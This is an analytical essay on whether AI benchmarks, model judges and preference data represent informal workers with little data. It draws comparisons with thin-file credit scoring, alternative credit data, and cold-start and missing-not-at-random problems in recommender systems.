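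*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a 98.6% correlation between Arena and ArenaHard, a later benchmark built from Arena's questions. The correlation is weak evidence that either reflects what most people want, because the questions come from the same kind of visitor. The paper also reports that a model won more comparisons on ArenaHard as the share of Arena data in its training mix rose from zero to 30% and then 70%. A developer could therefore improve a model's results on both by learning what Arena's visitors like.

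Giving more weight to neglected topics would correct only part of the problem, because people who ask about the same things evidently still write differently depending on where researchers collected their conversations. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained software to recognise which of seven public datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages in English. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. When the researchers matched pairs of datasets on topic, purpose, length and the way users followed up, the software still identified the source 75% to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

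These differences can affect test results. Developers increasingly evaluate assistants with simulated users, which are models trained to imitate the human side of a conversation. Suh and Chang found that assistants' scores, and the gaps between assistants, varied substantially with the dataset the simulated user was trained on. A simulated user trained on WildChat, whose users resemble heavy users elsewhere, may poorly represent someone who asks one short question a month.

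### How work benchmarks choose occupations

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal memo or a sales forecast. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, chose the occupations as follows:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.
2. They classified an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency.
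3. Within each sector, they selected the five digital occupations with the highest total wages.

They then recruited professionals with at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, to write the tasks.

The nine sectors leave out agriculture, and with it many informal workers. They include Adwoa's sector, retail trade, but her income would not count towards her occupation's wages because the wage figures come from a US Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers. The survey excludes the self-employed, owners of unincorporated businesses, household workers, unpaid family workers and farms.

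This probably changes the list of occupations only slightly in the United States, but the same method could change it greatly in a country where most work is informal. Suppose a country has a million street traders who earn $1,000 a year each and 50,000 employed accountants who earn $10,000 each. The traders earn $1 billion in total, twice as much as the accountants. A survey of registered employers would record $500 million for the accountants and nothing for the traders. GDP figures leave out less informal work than wage surveys do, because national statisticians usually add an estimate of unregistered output.

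GDPval would exclude Adwoa even with better income data, because most of her tasks are physical. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge leaving out manual work, which is reasonable in a test of which jobs AI can do. But the omission makes GDPval a poor guide to whom AI can help, since a trader who carries crates all morning may still want advice on prices.

GDPval's tasks also come with unusually complete instructions. Graders rated 89% of them as well specified. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. Newer models may do better, but a high score on detailed briefs is weak evidence that a model will answer well when someone asks a question aloud and doesn't mention that she has no refrigerator.

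### Mapping benchmarks to jobs

GDPval is broader than most tests of its kind. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to match tasks from 43 benchmarks to US occupations. The benchmarks concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Few of their tasks involve personal care and service jobs, which are low-paid, or skills for dealing with other people, such as the bargaining that takes up much of a trader's day.

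However, the tasks also include little well-paid work. Only 1.4% involved management and 0.3% involved legal work, although both are largely digital. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers favour tasks that are easy to describe and check. If so, most benchmarks omit informal work because it is inconvenient to test, whatever its economic value.

Newer benchmarks cover more occupations but don't come much closer to covering informal work. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) introduced GDPWorks, which adds 36 occupations, including bioinformatics scientists and purchasing managers, to GDPval's 44. *JobBench* (2026) selects tasks that workers say they want to delegate to AI. That approach could suit informal workers well if researchers asked them, but JobBench relies on a US list of occupational tasks.

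Even matching a benchmark's tasks perfectly to occupations would not show how much informal work it covers. A cleaner has the same occupation code with or without a contract, but only one without a contract is likely to ask what to do when a household doesn't pay her.

### Judges from rural India

*PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) recruited judges whom most evaluations miss. The team worked with Karya, an Indian data company that employs people in every state and focuses on rural and marginalised communities. Native speakers on the research team and at Karya wrote 20 questions in each of ten Indian languages: five about health, five about finance and ten about local culture. One finance question asked how a debit card differs from a credit card.

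Karya's workers used their smartphones to judge answers from 30 models, and explained their choices aloud so they didn't need to type. They compared pairs of answers and scored single answers for language, quality and invented facts. Three people judged each item, giving about 90,000 ratings. Workers received 10 rupees per item, or roughly 120 rupees an hour.

GPT-4 judged the same items. The table shows the average agreement as a kappa score, which is 0 if two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree:

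| Task | Workers with each other | Workers with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers, health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Choosing between two answers, local culture | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Scoring one answer, health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Scoring one answer, local culture | 0.47 | 0.24 |

GPT-4 could replace a worker nearly as well as another worker could when choosing between answers about health or finance, but it was a poor substitute when scoring a single answer about local culture. It also missed many invented facts. When the workers had found such errors in both answers, GPT-4 rated one answer as better 87% of the time, while the workers did so 53% of the time.

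Individual disagreements partly cancelled out in the rankings. The workers' and GPT-4's rankings based on paired comparisons had an average Kendall correlation of 0.76, which means that they put about 88% of pairs of models in the same order. A developer could therefore often rely on a model judge to determine which model is better, but not whether an answer is good enough for a particular community.

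The workers' preferences are also a reason to doubt the assumption that people like Adwoa want short answers. They tended to choose the longer of two answers, slightly more often than GPT-4 did, although the preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words. They also liked colloquial language and explanations with examples. But they were paid to assess the answers and didn't have to act on them before a market opened, so they may have valued detail more than they would if they needed the answers for their own work.

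Twenty questions per language is a small sample, however many people judge the answers. If a model answers 70% of such questions well, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 10 percentage points.

### What agreement with a model judge can hide

Model judges have improved since GPT-4, but their performance depends on the task. For *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), native speakers of five Indian languages each reviewed 320 labels from Google's Gemma 4, which had marked whether a model refused a request. Agreement was almost perfect except in Telugu, where the reviewer rejected 68 labels, 46 of them on four prompts. Recognising a refusal is much easier than judging whether advice would work in a particular village.

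On GDPval's professional tasks, an automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. This supports using the grader as a rough substitute for those experts, but not for people with different needs. Overall agreement can also be high when a grader often disagrees with a small group. If traders supply 10% of the judgements, and a grader agrees with them 50% of the time and with everyone else 80% of the time, overall agreement is still 77%.

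PARIKSHA can show how well models handle Indian languages and cultural questions, according to speakers of those languages. It can't show whether informal workers judge answers differently from formal workers, because the researchers recorded no personal details except native language. Many raters may well have worked informally outside Karya, but the data wouldn't distinguish a farm labourer from a rural schoolteacher with a pension.

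To separate the effects of informal work and language, researchers would need formal and informal workers who speak the same language to judge the same answers. If 45% of one group and 55% of the other prefer the short answer, a study with one judgement per person needs about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. PARIKSHA collected more than 6,000 ratings even in Marathi, the language with the fewest, though repeated ratings from one person provide less information than ratings from different people. Asking each rater how they earned a living would have added little to the cost.

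## What thin credit files show about people with little data

Lenders also have to make predictions about people who have left few records. A credit score predicts whether someone will repay a loan, and the lender finds out within a year or two whether they did. Researchers can therefore test directly whether predictions are less accurate for people with thin files, meaning credit records with few entries.

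The test has one large gap, because a lender sees repayment only from the people it lent to. Applicants with thin files who got a loan probably looked unusually safe in some other way, so a score's accuracy for them may not hold for rejected applicants.

### Less accurate scores for poorer and minority applicants

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured the accuracy of VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US credit score, for mortgage applicants. They combined credit records on 50 million people with property deeds and marketing data. They used names and addresses to infer who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and classed applicants as low-income if their estimated income was in the bottom quarter. The data don't show who worked informally, and mortgage applicants are probably better documented than most informal workers.

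Blattner and Nelson looked at rejected applicants' other debts to find out whether they would have repaid. About 91% of these applicants had a credit card, a car loan or some other credit. The researchers counted an applicant as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on such a debt within two years of applying.

According to a summary by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, repayment of other loans is very closely correlated with mortgage repayment. Among approved applicants who defaulted on another debt, 42% also fell behind on their mortgage, compared with 4% of those who had not. But about two thirds of those who fell behind on their mortgage had not defaulted on any other debt.

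The main measure of accuracy is the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who later defaulted had a worse score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect scoring gives 1.

| Applicants | AUC |
|---|---|
| Higher income | 0.868 |
| Low income | 0.787 |
| Non-minority | 0.863 |
| Minority | 0.805 |

The AUC was 9% lower for low-income applicants and 7% lower for minority applicants. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the score's advantage over guessing was 22% smaller for low-income applicants and 16% smaller for minority applicants. The gaps tended to be smaller among approved applicants, so a study of borrowers alone would have understated them.

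This is evidence that the scores are imprecise, but it can't show whether they also consistently overestimate or underestimate risk. The AUC depends only on how a score ranks people. If a lender overestimated every low-income applicant's risk by the same amount, the group's AUC would stay the same.

Earlier studies had found that people with the same score default at different rates depending on their group, and many readers took this as a sign of bias. In Blattner and Nelson's simulations, random noise alone produced this pattern when the groups differed in their actual risk. The pattern therefore doesn't prove bias, though it doesn't rule it out either.

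### Thin records or a bad model?

A score could be less accurate for minority applicants because its developers fitted it mainly to other people. To test this, Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit file. They then trained a separate model for each group, and also a single model that gave the groups equal weight. The table shows the remaining accuracy gaps for their most accurate type of model, in hundredths of AUC:

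| Training method | Gap by minority status | Gap by income |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| A separate model for each group | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| One model with reweighted data | 4.6 | 7.6 |

Neither remedy made much difference. Reweighting can correct the mix of people in a dataset, but it adds no information to a file with only two accounts.

The contents of the files mattered far more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants' files into nine types based on thickness, whether they included a mortgage and whether they showed past defaults. Differences in the mix of files explained 46% of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income ones. Thinness accounts for only part of this, because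 files with past defaults are also harder to score and more common in both groups.

The rest of the gap came mostly from people who had never defaulted. Adding data on payday loans, which ordinary credit files omit, didn't reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suggest that these applicants may have less stable incomes, which would make a first default hard to predict from any record. If so, longer records would only partly help informal workers, whose earnings can change from day to day.

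### How noise costs good borrowers their loans

Suppose two groups of 1,000 applicants are equally reliable. On a scale of creditworthiness, each group averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. The score's typical error is 5 points for the well-documented group and 10 for the thin-file group. A lender that knows this combines the score *s* with the group's average μ:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{h\,s + h_0\,\mu}{h + h_0}$$

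Here *h* is the precision of the score (one divided by its error variance) and *h*₀ is one divided by the variance of creditworthiness within the group. The score gets 80% of the weight for the well-documented group, but only 50% for the thin-file group. If the lender approves everyone with an estimate of at least 60, the results are as follows:

| | Well-documented group | Thin-file group |
|---|---|---|
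| Applicants who are truly at 60 or above | 159 | 159 |
| Score needed for approval | 62.5 | 70 |
| Applicants approved | 132 | 79 |
| Good borrowers approved | 102 | 52 |
| Good borrowers rejected | 57 | 107 |

An applicant whose true creditworthiness is 65 has a 69% chance of approval in the well-documented group and a 31% chance in the other.

The lender's estimates of creditworthiness are right on average for both groups, but its estimates for thin-file applicants are pulled further towards the prior, so they are too low for good borrowers and too high for bad ones. Applying a cut-off to these imprecise scores consistently disadvantages good borrowers with thin files.

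A more generous lender, with a cut-off of 40, would produce the opposite result for the group as a whole. It would approve 921 thin-file applicants and 868 well-documented ones, because many weak applicants would have too little data in their files to rule them out. Noise therefore lowers a group's approval rate only when the typical member falls below the cut-off.

### What equal precision would change

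Blattner and Nelson also estimated how many more loans disadvantaged applicants would get if credit scores were as precise for them as for others. To do this, they needed to know how often borderline applicants repay. US regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in poorer areas, and banks lend more freely there just before an exam. The extra loans go to borderline applicants, so if a bank makes ten extra loans and sees three extra defaults, borderline applicants default about 30% of the time.

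The paper's summary puts the reduction in approval gaps at about half for disadvantaged groups. Its detailed results support that only for minority applicants:

| | Minority applicants | Low-income applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 37.4% | 35.7% |
| Approval rate with equal precision | 45.4% | 36.5% |
| Approval rate of the comparison group | 54.5% | 53.5% |
| Gap before and after, in percentage points | 17.1 → 9.1 | 17.8 → 17.0 |

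The estimated noise probably explains much of the difference. Its standard deviation was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for non-minority ones, but only about 1.2 times as large for low-income applicants as for higher-income ones. More precise scores would also lead lenders to reject some low-income applicants whom they now approve by mistake.

Low income is probably the closer stand-in for informal work, so the small change is the more relevant result here. It is also less certain, because the estimated default rate for borderline low-income applicants was 13.8%, with a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points.

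Rejection can also keep a file thin, since a person who gets no loan adds no repayments to their record. Blattner and Nelson warn that current gaps in lending may therefore cause gaps in future data.

### Counting people who have no record

Even the number of people without a credit record has been hard to establish. In 2015, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) estimated that 25.9 million adults were "credit invisible" in December 2010. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara and Luce, 2025) lowered that figure to 13.5 million and put the number for 2020 at 7.0 million, or 2.7% of adults.

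The CFPB estimated how many adults had no credit file by subtracting the number of people with credit records from the number of adults in the census. But its sample of records left out anyone whose file contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts, so the estimate wrongly included these people. A smaller error lowered the estimate, because the CFPB counted people whose files showed only lenders' enquiries as having a record.

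The two corrections raised the share of adults with a record in 2010 from 89.0% to 94.2%, which cut the number who seemed to be missing by about half. When most people are on record, a small error in counting them causes a proportionally much larger error in any estimate of the missing made by subtraction.

The correction changed much less for lenders. Most of the newly found files were too old or too thin to score, so the share of adults without a score fell only from 19.3% to 18.5%. By 2020 it was 12.5%. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) similarly reports 7 million credit-invisible adults and another 25 million whose files are too thin to score.

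An AI developer could make the same mistakes. If it estimated the number of non-users by subtracting its accounts from a country's population, it would count some people who share an account as non-users, and it would miss some real non-users because other people have several accounts. Someone who has sent three messages appears in the logs, but the developer still can't predict much about her.

### Substitutes for a credit history

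Many people without a credit file leave other records, and lenders increasingly use these instead. Björkegren and Grissen (2017), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, tested whether phone records predict repayment in a South American country where 34% of adults had a bank account but 89% of households had a mobile phone. A phone company moved 7,068 prepaid customers to monthly bills, which gave each about $30 of credit. Because the company wanted to learn who would pay, it accepted people with good, bad and no credit histories. This largely avoided the usual problem that lenders can't observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid, at least among people who used their phones enough to receive the offer.

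The researchers used records of calls and texts, but not their content, to calculate about 5,500 indicators, such as how regularly a person made calls. They expected income to affect these patterns, since a salaried worker may spend in a monthly cycle and a vendor around market days. For customers with a credit file, mostly a thin one, their models had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.76, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for models based on the file. The models worked about as well for customers with no file (0.63 to 0.77). The data came from a company that develops such scores, and Grissen worked there when it was collected, which is a reason to want independent tests.

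Lee, Yang and Anderson (2026), in *Who Benefits from Alternative Data for Credit Scoring?*, simulated a card issuer's decisions with and without shopping records from Peru. In the simulation, adding these records raised the approval rate for people without a credit history from 16% to between 31% and 48%. The rate for people with a history stayed at around 88%.

*No credit history?* (Roddel, 2025) covers more than 45,000 customers of a group of retail businesses. Some had no credit history and had failed to get the issuer's card but had borrowed elsewhere, and Peru's national credit registry recorded whether they repaid. The study did not observe people whom every lender had turned down, or anyone who never shopped with these retailers. The latter group probably includes many people who buy their food at open-air markets.

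In earlier work, the researchers found that people who shopped on the same day each week were more likely to pay their card bills on time. A score that rewards this regularity could count against a day labourer who buys food whenever she has been paid, however reliably she repays. Anderson, Yang and Lee (2025) found in *Using Grocery Data for Credit Decisions* that the extra information becomes less valuable as people who do get a card build up a credit history.

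India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), launched in 2016, is a free system that lets customers of different banks pay each other by phone. It created new payment records for hundreds of millions of people. Alok, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Barriers to Financial Access*, compared lending in areas where banks joined UPI early with lending in areas where they joined late. They found no evidence that the additional lending raised default rates.

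The latest figures are from *Cross-Platform Digital Payments and Customer-Driven Data Sharing* (Puri, 2025). In areas with high exposure to UPI, the number of loans per person rose by about 20%, but loans to first-time borrowers rose by only 3.7%. Fintech companies made almost all of these additional first loans. Banks, which had far more customers, lent mainly to people who already had good credit.

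An earlier version of the study, *Open Banking and Digital Payments* (2024), includes roadside kiosk owners who borrowed from one large online lender, most of whom were probably informal workers. Those with more UPI payments had higher internal credit scores, larger loans and lower interest rates. The lender's decisions therefore track payment data, but these results don't show how kiosk owners who were paid in cash would have repaid.

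Some companies lend to people who work through their apps. Anthony Tan, chief executive of the Southeast Asian ride-hailing and delivery company Grab, writes in *AI and the Informal Economy* (2026) that Grab lent $3.2 billion to drivers and merchants last year, and that 68% of the borrowers had never had formal credit before. These are the company's own figures, and Tan gives neither a default rate nor the number of applicants Grab rejected. The figures show that a platform can lend on a large scale to people without a credit history, but they don't measure how well it judges them.

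### Who gains, and who looks worse

Despite these new methods, women, informal workers and owners of very small businesses remain under-represented among borrowers, according to *Cracking the Credit Code* (2026), a report on alternative credit data. One reason may be that the new methods also depend on recorded activity. People need a bank account and a phone to use UPI, and its effect on lending was strongest where cheap mobile internet had arrived early.

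Additional data can also help one group more than another. In *Properties of Alternative Data for Fairer Credit Risk Predictions*, Lee and Yang (2024) studied 30,005 credit card holders, 14% of whom were women. Scores based on ordinary data were about 2.3% less accurate for women than for men. The researchers then added data on supermarket purchases, testing each of 410 product categories separately. Some categories more than closed the gap, while others widened it by up to 70%. For example, if nearly all men buy cigarettes, knowing that a man buys them does little to help predict whether he will repay, but the same information may still be useful for a woman.

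People who leave no data trail may end up worse off when others start to leave one. Suppose 100 vendors all use cash. Half of them have a 5% risk of default and half have a 15% risk, but a lender can't tell them apart and assumes 10% for everyone. Then 40 of the safer vendors and 10 of the riskier ones switch to digital payments. The average risk among the remaining cash users is now 13%, so a safe vendor who still uses cash looks riskier although she has changed nothing.

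Evidence from India is consistent with this. In *Fintech Lending and Cashless Payments*, Ghosh, Vallée and Zeng (2026) compared small businesses that applied to an online lender and had similar credit scores and business characteristics. Applicants whose share of cashless payments was one standard deviation higher were 2 percentage points more likely to be approved, an increase of about a tenth over the usual rate. Their interest rates were half a percentage point lower, and those who borrowed were 2 percentage points less likely to default.

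The lender therefore has a good reason to treat cash as a warning sign. But the pattern holds on average, and some businesses presumably use cash only because their customers do. The study also doesn't show that cash users were worse off than before digital payments spread. Researchers would have to follow cash users' approval rates over time to establish that.

Non-adopters could also lose through competition. *The Buy Now Pay Later Divide*, a 2026 presentation on small merchants in India, reports that merchants who began offering instalment payments became 8 percentage points more likely to get a first formal loan. When the share of local merchants offering such payments rose by 10 percentage points, revenue fell by 0.66% for merchants who didn't offer them. This loss is small, and it probably reflects customers moving to other shops rather than lenders' judgements.

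### Debt, surveillance and gaming

New data can harm the person it describes. In the South American study, 11% of customers, nearly 800 people, defaulted. The phone company cut off service to anyone more than 15 days late and reported them to the credit bureau. For many of them, that report was the first entry in their credit history.

Low default rates don't show that borrowers are better off. Grab deducts repayments in proportion to a driver's daily income, which spares the driver a large bill in a bad week, but the company also gets its money before the driver can decide what to pay first. A study of whether such loans help would have to measure what borrowers and their families go without, as well as whether they repay.

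Lenders that use substitute data learn about much more than debt. Phone records show whom a person calls and where she is, and shopping records show whether she smokes. Ghosh and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between efficient lending and privacy. Their results suggest that refusing to share data hurts applicants, because a lender can take the refusal as a sign that they have something to hide. Formal consent gives little protection to someone who can't get a loan without agreeing to share her data.

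People may also change their behaviour to improve their score. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested this with 1,557 people in Kenya who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The researchers offered some of them up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high earners. Participants found it easier to change the calls and texts they sent than those they received, and easier to change an average than a more complex pattern.

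Standard models lost 23% of their predictive performance when participants knew the rule, while a model that accounted for how hard each behaviour is to change lost about 8%. Lenders therefore have some reason to keep their rules secret, but secrecy prevents honest applicants from finding out why they were rejected. A rule that rewards frequent calls also favours people who can afford to make them.

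### Preferences have no equivalent of repayment

If an assistant misreads Adwoa, the tomato seller in Kumasi, no later event reveals the error the way a missed payment reveals a lender's mistake. She may return the next day because the advice was good or because she has nobody else to ask. Even her sales figures might show only whether a pricing rule worked, not whether she would have preferred a shorter answer.

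A developer can partly test a system by hiding some of a person's later choices from it and checking whether it predicts them. This works for people who compare answers often, but someone who has never rated anything has no choices to hide, so the test is least informative about users with little data.

Researchers studying credit could also follow rejected applicants through their other loans, but no registry records what people who don't use an assistant prefer. The closest counterpart to the phone company's permissive lending would be to recruit people whether or not they use AI and ask them to judge answers.

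The size of the accuracy gap doesn't apply to assistants either. Default is a single outcome with roughly the same meaning for every borrower, whereas an assistant has to predict many different preferences. We therefore can't use a 9% lower AUC for low-income mortgage applicants to estimate how badly assistants misjudge informal workers. The finding that a better model can't replace information missing from a person's record does apply to assistants, provided they have no other way to get that information.

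An assistant can often learn what a user wants by asking. Adwoa can also tell it that an answer is too long, whereas a rejected loan applicant usually can't correct her credit score on the spot. A single mistake by an assistant probably does less harm than a refused loan. But the developer may never learn of that mistake, while a lender that wrongly approves a borrower notices because it loses money.

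## What recommender systems do with new and inactive users

Recommender systems choose songs, articles or products for each user. Like AI assistants, they predict preferences, which makes them a closer comparison than credit scores. Researchers who study how well these systems serve different users usually know how active each user is, and sometimes their age, gender or country, but not whether they work informally. Light users are therefore the closest available stand-in for informal workers, though a rough one.

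### Why an empty row gets what is popular

Many recommenders use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will like from the ratings of people with similar tastes. Suppose a video app has these ratings, from one to five stars:

| User | Football | Comedy | Price news | Storing vegetables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kofi | 5 | 4 | 1 | – |
| Yaw | 5 | 5 | – | 1 |
| Esi | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Ama | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
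| Efua | – | 1 | 5 | – |
| Adwoa | – | – | – | – |

Efua's two ratings are close to Ama's, so the app recommends her the video on storing vegetables. Adwoa, the tomato seller in Kumasi, has just joined and hasn't rated anything, so the app can't match her with similar users. It can only rank the videos for her by their average ratings, which puts football first (3.75) and storing vegetables last (2.3).

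If Adwoa then gives price news five stars, her row resembles Ama's and Efua's, and the storage video becomes her top recommendation. One rating is enough only because Ama has already rated that video. Without Ama, the app could still link Adwoa to Efua, but no user like them would have rated the storage video.

Larger systems often use matrix factorisation, which predicts user *u*'s rating of item *i* as

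$$\hat{y}_{ui} = c + a_u + b_i + v_u \cdot w_i$$

Here *c* is the overall average, *a* measures how generously the user rates, and *b* measures how well people in general rate the item. The last term matches a list of numbers for the user's tastes, *v*, with a similar list for the item, *w*. During training, developers penalise large values of *v* to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the ratings. If a user has no ratings, only the penalty applies, and it sets *v* to zero. The items then differ only in *b*, so every new user gets the same ranking. A few ratings move *v* only slightly away from zero, so recommendations for light users stay close to the popular choices, just as they do with a prior.

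### Songs people chose and songs drawn at random

Even when people do rate things, their ratings can be a poor guide to what they like, because they choose what to rate. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, using 2006 data on US users of LaunchCast, a Yahoo internet radio service where people could rate songs to influence what their station played. The researchers asked participants to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000, with a 30-second clip of each. They then compared 5,400 people's answers with the ratings those people had already given to songs in the set.

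Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer for the random songs. People hadn't simply become stricter, because in about 1,700 cases someone had rated the same song both ways, and those ratings agreed well. Using 400 of the participants, the researchers estimated how likely LaunchCast was to have a rating, depending on what the listener thought of the song:

| Rating the listener would give | Chance that LaunchCast had it |
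|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% |
| 2 stars | 1.1% |
| 3 stars | 2.7% |
| 4 stars | 6.3% |
| 5 stars | 22.5% |

Participants described their habits differently. About 78% said they "very often" rated songs they hated, compared with 94% for songs they loved and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Much of the discrepancy is probably because the station played few songs it expected a listener to hate, so listeners had few chances to rate them.

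A standard model trained on the chosen ratings missed the random ratings by 1.21 stars on average. A second model that also used the chances in the table missed by only 0.71. Making the standard model more complex improved its fit to the chosen ratings but slightly worsened its predictions for random songs. The second model's accuracy depended on the random ratings from those 400 people. When it had to adjust the chances itself during training, it still beat the standard model, but its error was far above 0.71. Marlin and Zemel found in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data* (2009) that models of this kind also ranked random songs better than the usual methods did.

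A developer who tests a model on logs from the same site may not notice that it is wrong about items users didn't rate. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, imagine a site that records only five-star ratings. A model trained on those ratings learns to predict five stars for everything, and it makes no errors on other ratings from the site, even if users would give every unrated item one star.

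The song study is strong evidence that ratings are missing not at random, but it doesn't cover people who rate few or no songs, because everyone in the main analysis had already rated at least ten. The size and form of the bias also depend on what users gain by rating. LaunchCast users could change their playlist by rating songs they loved or hated, whereas about 90% of ratings on YouTube at the time were five stars. The probabilities in the table therefore don't apply to a chatbot's thumbs-up button.

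### Counting rare ratings more heavily

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, proposed inverse propensity scoring, which rests on the same idea as Saito and colleagues' later correction for silent users. It divides each recorded error by its propensity, the chance that the system records that rating:

$$\text{estimated error} = \frac{1}{U \times I}\sum_{\text{recorded ratings}} \frac{\delta_{ui}}{p_{ui}}$$

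*U* is the number of users, *I* is the number of items, δ is the error in predicting a rating, and *p* is that rating's propensity. With the LaunchCast figures, each five-star rating would count about 4 times and each one-star rating about 71 times.

The researchers simulated film ratings for which they knew every true value, then compared two flawed sets of predictions. Half of the films predicted to get five stars had a true rating of one star in the first set and four stars in the second. The first set was clearly worse, with an average error of 0.102 stars against 0.026. But the errors estimated from the recorded ratings alone were 0.011 for the first set and 0.173 for the second, because the recorded ratings included so few one-star ratings. Inverse propensity scoring gave the correct figures for both.

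In real data, developers have to estimate the propensities. Schnabel and colleagues estimated them for the LaunchCast ratings using a small sample of the random-song ratings, and the mean squared error fell by almost half, from 1.89 to 0.99. In another test, 290 online workers shopped for a coat, then each rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 chosen at random. The researchers estimated these propensities from traits such as the shopper's age and the coat's colour, without random ratings, and the error fell by only 9%. The two datasets differ in many ways, but the results fit the earlier finding that a few random ratings are very useful.

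Some methods for correcting bias rely on propensities, which are estimates of how likely each user is to rate each item. The survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) calls checking these estimates an open problem when users choose what to rate. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) uses propensities to correct for bias that arises from several factors at once.

Like Saito and colleagues' correction, the method fails for people who never leave a record. Suppose a fifth of users never rate anything, and a system's average error is 1.5 stars for them and 0.5 for everyone else. The true average error is 0.7 stars. The formula adds up only the recorded errors but divides by all users, so it gives 0.4, as if the error for users who never rate were zero.

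### Active users get better recommendations

Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, measured the gap between active and less active users in three collections of Amazon reviews from 1996 to 2014. They compared the 5% of users with the most reviews with everyone else. For each user, a model ranked products that the person had really reviewed among 100 that they hadn't. The score is 100 if the real ones come first and 0 if none is in the top ten. The table shows results for one of the four models, a neural network, before and after a correction:

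| Products | Most active 5% | Everyone else | Most active 5%, corrected | Everyone else, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 61.8 | 32.7 | 40.9 | 35.9 |
| Groceries | 68.3 | 36.1 | 50.0 | 39.2 |
| Health | 61.7 | 30.9 | 42.6 | 33.5 |

The other three models produced similar gaps. Some of the difference may come from the test, since active users probably had more real products for a model to find. Guessing would score about 4.5 for a user with one such product and 6.2 for a user with three. That advantage is small compared with the 32-point gap, though it could be larger for a model that outperforms guessing.

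The gap depended on how the researchers defined the groups. For groceries, it was 32 points when they grouped people by number of reviews, 27 by total spending, and 13 by the most expensive item a person had bought. This suggests that having little data matters more than buying cheap things. But every user had left at least five reviews, so the study doesn't cover people with almost no data.

The correction selects ten products for each user from a longer list, maximizing predicted scores while keeping the gap between groups below a set limit. It raised the overall average slightly because less active users are 95% of the total. But it narrowed the gap mainly by making recommendations worse for active users, who lost 18 points for groceries while less active users gained 3. It also requires a measure of how good each person's list is, which is hardest to get for new users. A later replication,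 *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022), found that the correction's success depends heavily on how disadvantaged users are defined.

### Age, gender and country

Gaps in recommendation accuracy between demographic groups seem to arise partly from differences in activity. In *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021) studied 358,868 users of the music service Last.fm and 6,040 users of the film site MovieLens. Recommendations were less accurate for women than for men, and they became steadily less accurate with age. How much a person had used the service predicted accuracy better than any demographic trait. On Last.fm, 24% of users aged 34 or over were in the least active of seven usage groups, compared with 8% of those aged 19 or 20.

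Last.fm users from countries with more users also got better recommendations, but the researchers found no such trend by GDP. The number of users a country has in the data may therefore matter more than its wealth. This is weak evidence about poor people, because Last.fm users in poor countries may have been fairly well off.

The researchers removed Last.fm users with 40 or fewer artists, roughly 10% of the total, to avoid the cold-start problem of serving people with almost no history. MovieLens included only people with at least 20 ratings. Among the remaining Last.fm users, those with the least history got better recommendations than those with slightly more. One possible reason is that they had named favourite artists when they signed up. Another is that people who are badly served may keep using a service only for easy requests, as earlier research on search engines found, which makes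 their measured success high. An AI assistant's logs could mislead in the same way if traders found its business advice useless and now ask it only for translations.

### A human editor against an algorithm

Sites can show new users something other than what is popular. *The Editor and the Algorithm* (Claussen, Peukert and Sen, 2021) compared an algorithm with a human editor on the homepage of a large German news site from December 2017 to May 2018. Each visit was randomly assigned to show either the editor's or the algorithm's choice as the fourth article. The algorithm picked from about 80 articles that the editor had placed on the page. If it had no data on a reader, it relied on what other people were reading, and it gave more weight to the reader's own clicks as they accumulated.

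The editor did better than the algorithm for readers with up to three earlier visits. The algorithm did better from around five visits, and by 50 it got 18.5% more clicks than the editor. Further visits added little. The fourth article got only about 27 clicks per 1,000 visits, so an 18.5% increase is about five more clicks per 1,000 visits.

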